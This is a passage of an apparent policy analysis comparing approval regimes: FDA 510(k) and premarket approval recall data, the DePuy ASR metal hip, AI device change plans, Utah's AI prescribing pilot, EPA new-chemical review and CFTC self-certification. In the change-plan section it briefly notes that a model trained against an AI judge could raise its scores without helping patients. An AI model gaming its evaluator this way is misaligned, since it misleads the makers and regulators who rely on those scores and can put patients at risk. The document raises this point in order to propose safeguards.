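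The difference in evidence is large but not absolute. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) cite earlier research which found that only 27% of the studies supporting heart and blood vessel devices that went through PMA had randomly assigned patients to treatments.

### What recalls show about each route

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a device that breaks FDA's rules. One laser maker recalled two consoles because their labels lacked a DANGER symbol, while another company recalled a bone putty that could catch fire during surgery. FDA grades recalls by severity, and the most serious category, Class I, is for a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The term is easy to misread because FDA also uses "Class I" for the lowest-risk devices.

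Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, looked up how each device on FDA's high-risk recall list for 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Of the 113 recalls, 80 (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k) and 19% involved devices approved through PMA. Critics of 510(k) often quote the 71%, but it doesn't measure how likely a 510(k) device is to be recalled. Many more devices go through 510(k) than PMA, so 510(k) would have the larger share of recalls even if its devices were much safer.

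The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* includes Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures showing that from 2003 to 2007 FDA cleared about 12,100 devices through 510(k) and approved about 170 original PMA applications. As a rough comparison, 510(k) accounted for about 99% of the new devices but 71% of the most serious recalls.

Dubin and colleagues followed every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017, 28,246 through 510(k) and 310 through premarket approval (PMA), until its first recall or the end of 2019. After nine years, the chance of a recall was 12.6% for a 510(k) device and 32% for a PMA device. For the most serious recalls, the chances were 0.9% and 5.8%, respectively. 510(k) devices still accounted for 97% of all recalls.

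Earlier researchers had found the opposite, partly because they counted devices differently. One team listed nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and found that 0.45% had a serious recall. Dubin and colleagues think the team probably counted each supplement as a separate device, which would make the rate look far lower.

Dubin's figures show that the raw share of recalls is useless for comparing the routes. As with water permits, the riskier cases take the stricter route, so the figures don't show that PMA makes devices more dangerous. FDA also more often requires makers of PMA devices to keep studying them after approval, which turns up more faults. Injury reports are incomplete, and faults are easier to spot in devices that doctors use often.

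The GAO figures allow a crude comparison of the two routes at similar risk, because FDA cleared some Class III devices through 510(k). It cleared 228 from 2003 to 2007, about 2% of all clearances, yet they made up 13 of the 80 cleared devices in the 2011 recall study. Dividing recalls by authorizations gives about six serious recalls per 100 Class III devices cleared through 510(k), twelve per 100 devices approved through PMA, and fewer than one per 100 for the remaining 510(k) devices. The years don't match, the numbers are small, and many of the recalled devices must have reached the market before 2003. But recall rates differ much more between risk classes than between routes.

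### Devices built on recalled devices

Two JAMA studies from January 2023 avoid most of this problem by comparing 510(k) devices with one another. Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract the predicates from the submissions for 35,176 devices that FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of these devices had been recalled in one of the two more serious categories. If a device's predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, its chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher. Recall was also more likely for devices that cited more predicates and slightly less likely for devices whose newest predicate was older.

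However, only about 280 of the devices (0.8%) had predicates with that many open recalls. The estimate implies that about a fifth of those were recalled, or around 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices. Refusing clearance to all 280 would therefore have reduced the number of recalled devices by less than 2%.

The link is stronger for the most serious recalls. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had such a recall from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had used a predicate that also had such a recall. In a second analysis, devices that relied on a predicate with such a recall were 6.4 times as likely to later have one themselves as devices that relied on matched predicates without one.

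The difference is large even at 3.6, the bottom of its margin of error. It may arise partly because some kinds of device are hard to make safely, so that a new device and its predicate fail for separate reasons. Matching may not remove this effect completely. The cause matters less to a regulator, because a predicate's serious recall is a warning sign that FDA can look up before it clears the next device. The rules still let manufacturers use such a predicate.

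Recent studies have added detail without changing the overall recall rates much. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 11.1% of the 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 had been recalled. Among plastic surgery devices, the rate ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants and fixation hardware, a group of only 41 devices. All of these devices were cleared through 510(k), so the route alone is a weak indicator of a particular device's risk.

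Full premarket approval (PMA) also misses many serious faults. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues at Yale, who examined 193 high-risk devices with PMA. By July 2025, 35.2% had had a serious recall, a median of 2.6 years after approval. The main clinical studies had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Most features of a device and its evidence did not predict which devices would have recalls. However much evidence the agency demands, review before launch has limited value against faults that take years to appear, so a sensible rule for such products has to include long follow-up.

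### How a metal hip reached the market

In a total hip replacement, a surgeon fixes a metal stem in the thighbone, topped by a ball that turns in a cup in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both rubbing surfaces are metal, and wear can release cobalt and chromium particles into the body. FDA put these hips in Class III, but they reached patients through 510(k) because the 1976 device law let some older Class III types use that route temporarily, until FDA either moved them to a lower class or required PMA. In 1990 Congress told FDA to set a schedule for making those decisions. By December 2012, FDA had still neither reclassified 19 of the Class III types nor required PMA for them.

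*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traced one such hip, the ASR XL from Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The chain went back to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had long since discontinued them because surgeons had to replace them so much more often than other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The three could still serve as the starting point for later clearances because makers had lawfully sold them before the law took effect.

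In 2005 DePuy won clearance for the ASR hip, with heads from 39 to 55 millimeters across. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) names three predicates, which were a metal liner that fits inside a cup, another company's metal hip, and a set of heads and sleeves. The ASR had no separate liner, since its cup was a single piece of metal. DePuy based its case on similarities in design, materials and intended use. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for the device shows that the agency received the submission in March 2004 and took almost 17 months to clear it.

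DePuy then used the ASR as a predicate for its successor, the ASR XL. The 2008 submission, which the regulatory database Innolitics reproduces, covers heads from 57 to 63 millimeters and contains no clinical data. "A modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes," DePuy wrote. FDA received the submission on April 7 and cleared the device 86 days later, on July 2.

According to RAPS, a study in The Lancet found that metal-on-metal hips failed 2% more often with each extra millimeter of head diameter. If that held across the whole range, a 63-millimeter head would fail about 17% more often than a 55-millimeter one and about 60% more often than a 39-millimeter one. A reviewer would not find any single step of two millimeters alarming. Ardaugh and colleagues also object to what they call a split predicate. Each main feature of the ASR XL had appeared in some earlier hip, but no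 earlier hip had combined them all.

The laboratory tests used in place of patient data also proved inadequate. After the recall, FDA ordered the five US makers of these hips to study them, and received analyses of more than 2,000 failed implants. According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, the failed parts had worn more than the tests in the original submissions predicted. Wear appeared greater with larger heads and with cups that covered less of the head.

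In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had replaced about 13% of ASR XL hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* gives the British benchmark as 10% after ten years. A five-year figure from 2010 must come largely from hips implanted before the 2008 clearance, so the basic design was already failing and adding larger sizes cannot be the whole explanation. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the first Australian reports of high replacement rates for the ASR to 2007, though these may concern a sister version that resurfaces the joint. FDA could have asked about these reports before clearing the XL, but its reviewers were deciding whether the new hip resembled the old one.

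DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and worldwide in August 2010. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the recall in the middle severity category. Studies that count only the most serious recalls therefore omit one of the best-known device failures of the period. Recalling a hip also helps much less than recalling a wheelchair, because the patient needs another operation.

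Surgical meshes have a similar ancestry. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied the 77 meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. They had ancestry information for 74 and traced 52 of those back to meshes on sale before 1976. Twelve of the 74 descended from one of three meshes that makers had recalled for design or material flaws that seriously harmed patients. Those three had been on the market for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other makers to base new meshes on them.

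Over successive clearances, a device's use can change as well as its design. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* describes how a hernia mesh was the predicate for the ProteGen sling, which became the predicate for other pelvic meshes. Nobody had tested the hernia mesh in the pelvic floor. In 2016 FDA moved transvaginal mesh into Class III, which requires premarket approval.

### FDA's defense

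In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, finished a review of the program's first 35 years. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the review found that substantial equivalence did not adequately guarantee safety and called for a replacement. FDA kept the program and has since defended it.

FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* mainly argues that recalls are rare, with under 2% of 510(k) devices a year having one in the two more serious categories. That fits Dubin's finding of 12.6% over nine years, or about 1.5% a year. The low rate is a good answer to the claim that 510(k) devices fail often, but it answers the Institute of Medicine less well, because recalls mostly catch devices that are defective or break the rules. A device that works as designed but does patients little good may never be recalled. An average over thousands of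 devices, many of them harmless, can also hide a bad record for a few kinds of implant.

FDA also points out that it now asks for much more information. The average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. But length is a poor measure of evidence. The old wear tests for metal hips, for example, would have underestimated wear no matter how many pages of results a manufacturer submitted. FDA does not report how many submissions contain clinical data.

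FDA's removal of bad predicates is the reform that most directly affects predicate chains. Since 1976 it has barred makers from using 1,758 devices as predicates, and 84% of those removals came after the start of 2012. The removals stop some chains from growing, but FDA has removed only about half as many predicates in five decades as it cleared devices in 2025 alone. It removes them by moving a whole type of device into Class III, which takes a long time. A maker's voluntary recall does not disqualify a predicate. In 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device center, said that the law required the agency to clear devices citing an eligible predicate unless FDA or a court had ordered the older device off the market. This is a serious weakness in a preset test, because an official could know that the predicate was bad and still have to accept the comparison.

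The strongest defense of the 510(k) route is its speed. Patients who need a slightly better wheelchair gain nothing from years of trials, and FDA argues that reviewing such devices more strictly would take staff away from novel and dangerous ones. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, one of Everhart's co-authors, agrees that the route is good for innovation and competition. In Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), she recommends keeping the route but adding guidance on the features that her team linked to recalls. In *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, Diana Zuckerman argued that 510(k) fees are too small to pay for a review that is both thorough and fast, so either the fees or the review times must increase.

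Ending 510(k) altogether would be very expensive. In 2025 FDA authorized 79 devices through 510(k) for each original PMA, and MedTech Dive reports that FDA's device center already received 21,780 submissions of all kinds that year. Moving only the misplaced high-risk devices to PMA would have been a much smaller job. From 2003 to 2007 makers sent FDA 342 submissions for Class III devices through 510(k), alongside 217 original PMA applications. Requiring PMA for all of them would have raised the PMA caseload to about two and a half times its size, a real burden but one Congress could have funded. FDA did not require PMA for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016, almost six years after DePuy's recall, and none of these hips is now on the US market with FDA approval.

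## AI medical devices and changes authorized in advance

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices reached 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three quarters are for radiology. As of that month, the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

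*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers the 950 AI devices that FDA had authorized by June 2024. Of these, 924 (97%) came through 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with an older device. Another 22 came through De Novo classification and four through premarket approval. Of the 717 radiology devices with public documents, only 33 (5%) had prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the cases.

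### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024 and noted whether FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these.

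About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. That figure counts repeat recalls of the same device. Counting each device once, about 3.4% had a recall in their first year and 8.2% within five years. Dubin's figure for all 510(k) devices is 12.6% over nine years, a similar yearly rate, so AI devices don't appear to be recalled much more often than others. The recalls may also look early because many of the devices were new. FDA authorized 221 of them in 2023 alone, and by November 2024 those had been on the market for less than two years, too short a time for late recalls.

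The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too fast. Another explanation is that large public companies sell more scanners and other machines, which can fail in ways that software alone cannot. The study did not adjust for this. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers, although they come from public records.

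Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, half of those within 458 days of authorization. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software sold alone, which suggests that hardware is a major factor in recalls.

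The rate was also 7.8% for devices without a clinical study, against 2.6% for devices with one. But the gap shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Missing clinical evidence is a plausible warning sign, but these studies do not establish that it causes recalls.

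Recall figures also miss some software faults. A maker can correct an error in an ordinary update, which will not appear in the data Lee and colleagues used unless the company labels it a recall.

### The preauthorized change plan

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US device law is designed for products that stay much as they were when FDA reviewed them. This works better for a wheelchair than for an AI model, which its maker may want to retrain whenever new scans come in. Under the ordinary rules, any significant retraining needs a new submission. Innolitics found a median wait of 142 days for AI devices cleared in 2025.

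In December 2022 Congress created an alternative by adding section 515C to the device law. A maker can now ask FDA to authorize a plan for future changes along with the device. If a later change is consistent with the plan, the maker needs no new submission. Approval of each change is therefore self-executing, since the maker runs the tests in the plan and can release the update as soon as it passes.

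FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan should contain. The plan should start by describing the planned modifications in a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, with the expected frequency of updates. The maker must also explain whether people will install the changes or software will do it automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

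The next part is the protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The maker has to keep the test data separate from the training data. It should compare each new version with the original device as well as the latest version, so that small losses in performance cannot add up unnoticed. If a version fails for reasons connected with the plan, the maker must record the failure and not release that version.

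The last part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Section 515C also limits the kind of drift from one product to the next that occurred with metal hips. A company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version FDA reviewed. It cannot use a version the maker later changed under the plan, unless FDA has since cleared that version.

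A plan can cover better accuracy, new sources of the same kind of data, and some improvements for a particular group of patients. It cannot change the device's intended use, and it can rarely extend the conditions or patients the device is for. FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict a crisis before it starts |
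| Skin lesion software for clinicians | Running on more smartphones that meet the camera specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling to patients |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with one condition, using the agreed tests | Making the same change but judging it against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube checker | Catching more misplaced tubes | Also looking for collapsed lungs |

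If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek a seizure or a court order. These are real powers to stop a device, but FDA must first learn of the departure. The maker decides whether a change fits the plan and documents it in its own quality records. FDA expects a summary of past changes with the maker's next application. Users should learn of updates sooner, through the labeling.

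### Retraining an image reader

Suppose FDA has authorized software whose original version catches 85% of misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Under its plan (the numbers here are invented), the maker may retrain the model on new X-rays but must then test it on 400 unseen X-rays of misplaced tubes, along with others showing correctly placed tubes. The maker may release the new version if the 95% confidence interval for the share of misplaced tubes caught is entirely above 85% and no more than 10% of the correctly placed tubes trigger false alarms.

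The retrained model catches 364 of the 400, or 91%, with a confidence interval of about 88% to 93%. If its false alarm rate is 9%, the maker can update the labeling, inform the hospitals and release the model. If the rate is 12%, the maker can't release it under the plan, even if many radiologists would accept more false alarms to catch more misplaced tubes.

The number of test cases matters as much as the pass mark. If the maker had tested the new version on only 50 misplaced tubes and it had caught 46, the score would have been 92%, but with an interval of about 81% to 97%. The new version could easily have been worse than the old one.

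An update to Fibresolve shows how much depends on the limits in a change plan. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by people at the maker, describes how version 2 passed under such a plan. It had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance.

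In a test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, version 2 found 37 of the 83 and version 1 found 34. Version 2 also correctly cleared 88.0% of the patients without the disease, compared with 86.6% for version 1. Neither improvement was statistically significant. A version that found only 31 of the 83, three fewer than version 1, would still have passed the 10-point test. A loose margin may be reasonable for software that only supports a diagnosis, but passing does not prove that the update is better.

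The maker also reused the 300 patients from version 1's main study, which makes the comparison between versions fair. None of these patients were in the training data. But if a company tests many candidate versions on the same patients and keeps the best, that version may pass partly by luck. A plan could guard against this by limiting the number of attempts or requiring new patients after a few updates.

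A similar problem arises when a company uses one AI model to grade another's answers and choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance sets no accuracy threshold for such AI judges. A model trained to raise its scores from the judge could do so without helping patients. The paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge selects under a change plan. It describes much of the evidence on these judges as still preliminary.

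### Few makers use the plans

FDA authorized 168 AI devices in 2024, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Innolitics counted change plans in 30 of 295 clearances in 2025 (10%). The two counts may have used different methods, but they don't suggest that use of the plans is growing rapidly. RAPS reports that researchers who studied the plans from 2023 to 2025 called the low uptake a "missed opportunity".

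Some makers may have trouble describing their future changes precisely enough to get a plan authorized, and advance authorization saves no time for those that can't. Others may be content with small updates that don't need FDA's permission anyway.

There is no public compliance rate for these plans, and no published audit appears to have compared the updates makers released with the changes and tests FDA authorized. The Fibresolve paper is useful because it reports the limits and the results together, but it covers only one update, and a company that had broken its plan would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. FDA could measure compliance much better by requiring a short notice of each update with its test results, and then inspecting a random sample. Makers would still not have to wait for a response before releasing an update.

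### Approving companies instead of products

FDA also ran a more ambitious pilot from 2017 to 2022, software precertification, which explored approving companies based on their internal processes. Nine companies participated, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*.

Under the Pre-Cert program, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes it, FDA would first have assessed whether a company was well run, and then determined whether a product needed review before launch. Products that did would have gone through a shorter review. After launch, the company would have used data from real patients to check that the product still worked.

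The pilot ended because FDA lacked the legal power to make it permanent. FDA conceded this in its final report, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. Three US senators had already questioned FDA's authority in 2018, according to Enzyme's *FDA Pilot SaMD Precertification Program Offers Few Insights* (2022).

The pilot ended because of a legal obstacle, without showing whether approving companies is safe. There is reason to doubt that it is, because a good company can make a bad product. Johnson & Johnson's DePuy was a large, established manufacturer when it sold the ASR hip. In the study by Lee and colleagues, public companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, though the machines they make may explain part of the difference. A company's record can help an agency decide where to inspect first, but it is weak evidence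 about a new model.

### Health software that needs no FDA review

On January 6, 2026, FDA widened the range of software that companies can sell without its review by revising two guidance documents, one on software that helps clinicians make decisions and one on low-risk wellness products. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the head of FDA said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. FDA did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

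Under the new policy, FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It will also scrutinize wellness products that measure things like blood pressure or blood glucose less closely. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), the eased enforcement also covers certain prediction software.

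A company's claims about its product can bring the product back under review. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that FDA may step in if a low-risk product refers to a disease, supports urgent decisions or relies on unvalidated data. A wristband might avoid review if sold for general fitness but need it if sold to detect high blood pressure. Lawyers disagree about how much the policy has changed. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the updates add some flexibility but are not wholesale revisions.

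For the products it covers, the policy works much like a permit by rule without notice. These products are not among the 1,614 on FDA's list, so researchers cannot use that list to study how often they fail. FDA also skipped the public comment that Biber and Ruhl expect before a general permit, and lost a chance to learn which products might not belong under the policy.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

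Utah lets an AI system renew some prescriptions, with less oversight after a preset number of renewals. The state's AI office can waive certain state laws for a trial to gather data for legislators, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The pilot lets the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers sample about 10%.

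Renewals are a sensible place to start because a licensed clinician has already chosen the drug. But Utah's list includes psychiatric drugs, and a patient's health may have changed since the first prescription. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) calls the state's approach flawed and urges wariness. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes concerns that the renewal system may need FDA review as a device and that federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe. Utah could not waive either requirement.

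The number of renewals an AI system has completed doesn't show how well it performed. If reaching 250 renewals is enough to loosen oversight, the pilot will advance regardless of what the physicians find. To make this step depend on performance, Utah would have to define a serious error beforehand, set the highest acceptable rate of such errors, and keep full review in place if the system exceeds it.

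The count is also too small to detect rare errors. If the system made a serious error in one renewal in 200, there would be a 29% chance of seeing none in the first 250. Even a perfect record could not rule out an error rate of 1%. That much uncertainty may be acceptable for a drug with mild side effects, but not for one that can kill at the wrong dose.

A busy physician may approve a plausible renewal without checking it carefully. In at least some cases, the physician should therefore decide whether to renew before seeing the AI system's decision, and someone independent of the company should judge the disagreements. Reviewers should also contact patients some weeks later, because the harm from a wrong renewal may not be apparent right away. If the company replaces the model after the 250th renewal, the count should start again unless the new version first passes a fixed comparison with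 the old one.

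## Approval when a clock runs out in chemicals and futures markets

In June 2016 Congress moved the whole US program for new industrial chemicals from default approval to required EPA sign-off. EPA ran the program before and after the change, and the same industry submitted the applications, so this is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the two designs. However, Congress changed other parts of the law on the same day.

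### Two procedures for a new chemical

Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to send EPA a premanufacture notice 90 days before it started producing a new chemical. EPA could restrict or stop production within those 90 days, but if it did nothing, the company could start. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal risk determination for about 20% of submissions. It "dropped" the other 80% from review and let those chemicals go to market. A scientist had probably found some of them acceptable, and others may have received little attention, but the 80% figure does not separate the two groups.

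The company now sends the same notice but cannot start until EPA has made a finding about the solvent's risks. If EPA finds that the solvent is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If the solvent may present such a risk, or EPA has too little information to judge, the agency issues an order. The order may limit how the company makes or uses the solvent, or forbid production until the company supplies test results. EPA still has 90 days, and can take up to 90 more for good cause, but a missed deadline no longer lets the company start.

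### Restrictions, waits and filings

| | Default approval (fiscal 2013–2015) | Sign-off (June 2016 to October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices a year | 628 | 152 in fiscal 2025 |
| Share ending in an order that restricted or blocked the chemical | 5% | 46% |
| Share ending in an order, a rule on new uses or a withdrawal | 35% | 66% |
| New substances entering production a year | 355 | 106 in fiscal 2025 |

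The earlier figures come from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, and the later ones from tables that EPA updated in November 2025. The percentages are approximate. The earlier ones are EPA's actions divided by the notices filed in the same years. The later ones use completed cases as the denominator and include some microbes and new uses of old chemicals.

Restrictions clearly became more common, but the size of the increase depends on what counts as a restriction. Orders rose about ninefold as a share of cases. Before 2016, however, EPA often used a lighter tool, a rule requiring companies to notify it before putting a chemical to a significant new use. Many companies also withdrew their notices when EPA was about to act. A fairer comparison also counts these rules and withdrawals, and by that measure the share roughly doubled.

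Results also varied widely under the new law. In fiscal 2017 EPA restricted 271 substances and allowed 80 without restrictions. Two years later it restricted 79 and allowed 267. The statute was the same in both years, so the difference must come from how officials applied it or from which cases they finished. Requiring sign-off ensures that an official makes a decision, but it doesn't determine how strict the official will be. EPA blocked production outright in only 23 of 2,357 completed cases, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders.

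Waits became much longer under the new law. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA finished 7% of its premanufacture reviews within 90 days in 2017, 14% in 2019 and 6% in 2021. More than half took over 180 days in each full year from 2017 to 2021. Under the old law, most companies could have started production after 90 days.

EPA disputes that it was late. A company may voluntarily suspend the 90-day clock, and EPA obtained a suspension in almost every case that took longer than 90 days. By its own count, EPA exceeded the deadline without a suspension only 22 times in six years, each time probably because of a data entry error. A company that refuses a suspension risks an unfavorable finding on an incomplete file, so its consent is weak evidence that it was content to wait. A program's official record of met deadlines can therefore depend on who is able to stop the clock.

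The backlog has barely moved since. EPA had 564 cases of all kinds pending in April 2025 and 583 that November. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports 571 on June 1, 2026, and predicts that EPA will keep missing its deadlines for the rest of the year. The American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group, calculated in January that 92% of active premanufacture cases had passed 90 days and 69% had passed a year. Companies were responsible for some of this waiting. In November 2025, they owed EPA more information or a signature in 144 of the 446 full notices then pending.

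The old and new laws handle a shortage of reviewers differently. In fiscal 2025, EPA received 175 valid notices and completed 148 reviews. Under the old law, the companies behind 27 unfinished reviews could have begun production when their 90 days ran out, even if no one had properly examined the chemicals. Under the new law, the queue grew by 27 cases. The FREE Act's 180-day deadline would have the same effect as the old law on other federal permits. Anyone who sets a fixed period for government testing, such as the 30-day federal access period for AI models, also has to decide what happens if the testers haven't finished.

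Sign-off does not always mean long delays. EPA reviews genetically engineered microbes under the same law with the same 90-day limit, and it finished between 62% and 97% of those reviews on time each year. It received only a few dozen notices a year and allowed all but one of the 159 microbes without restrictions. Review was fast where there were few cases and nearly all were harmless, which is also where self-executing approval would have added the least risk.

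### What else changed in 2016

The new law also made the test stricter. EPA must now judge a chemical's risk without weighing the cost of controls, and it must consider groups that are more exposed or more vulnerable, such as workers. It must also issue an order when it has too little information. The stricter test would have produced more restrictions even if Congress had kept the old default, so the table cannot show how much of the increase came from requiring sign-off.

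EPA attributes the delays mainly to a fivefold increase in its workload, because it now has to make a determination for every notice instead of one in five. That estimate doesn't account for the fall in filings. One-fifth of the notices in fiscal 2013 to 2015 would be about 130 a year, and EPA received 175 notices in fiscal 2025, about a third more. The number of decisions alone therefore no longer explains the backlog, although the increase was much larger in fiscal 2017, when there were 450 notices, and each determination may take more work than before.

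EPA's toxics office was short of staff. In fiscal 2022 it had 305 full-time posts, against the 374 it thought it needed, and that June the new chemicals division had only two specialists in human health risks. EPA had caused part of the problem itself by moving about 15% of the new chemicals staff to other work in a 2020 reorganization. GAO blamed poor workforce planning as well as scarce resources. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that by January 2025 GAO had sided with manufacturers who blamed the lack of a standardized review process. With better management, EPA could presumably have approved chemicals faster.

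A new EPA fee rule also came in just as premanufacture notices fell from 371 in fiscal 2018 to 178 in fiscal 2019. Higher fees may have deterred companies that would have tolerated the delay, and some may have stopped filing because they expected a long wait. Either way, a count of pending cases leaves out chemicals that companies never submitted.

Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are usually safer than the ones they replace, so slow reviews prolong exposure to the older chemicals. An environmental group replied that Congress wanted thorough reviews, that speed was the wrong way to judge them, and that companies could shorten the wait by sending complete information at the start. EPA's figures can't settle the disagreement because they cover restrictions and review times, not illnesses or polluted rivers. They do show that fully reviewing every notice would have been inefficient.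 From 1979 to June 2016, companies sent EPA about 40,000 premanufacture notices but reported starting production only about 14,000 times, so much of the effort would have gone to chemicals that nobody went on to make.

### Futures contracts that can trade the next day

In futures markets, by contrast, Congress loosened the approval rules. A futures contract fixes the terms of a trade that will settle later, which lets a farmer or an airline guard against price changes. Until 2000, an exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for each new contract and had to show that the contract would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress then let exchanges certify their own contracts.

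The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, explains the procedure. The exchange sends the CFTC the contract's terms, with an explanation and analysis, and certifies that the contract complies with the law and the CFTC's regulations, which require, among other things, that it not be easy to manipulate. The CFTC must receive the filing at least one business day before listing, so trading can start the next business day. An exchange that wants more certainty can ask for approval first.

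The CFTC has limited power to stop a contract once an exchange has certified it. It can suspend the listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or considers changing the contract's terms, and it can bring an enforcement case. A 2010 law also lets it ban some event contracts, which typically pay a fixed sum if something happens, such as a rise in inflation or a football team's win. It may ban an event contract that involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. It has 90 days to review a contract and asks the exchange to suspend trading during the review.

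Most event contracts reach the market through self-certification, according to Unchained's *CFTC warns exchanges against template style self certifications for event contracts*. Exchanges certified 131 in 2021, similar numbers in the next three years, and about 1,600 in 2025, according to a CFTC notice reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026). Exchanges had been able to self-certify since 2000, so the procedure alone cannot explain the jump. Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC 'streamlines' self-certification process amid prediction boom*, attributes the jump to a shift in regulatory policy.

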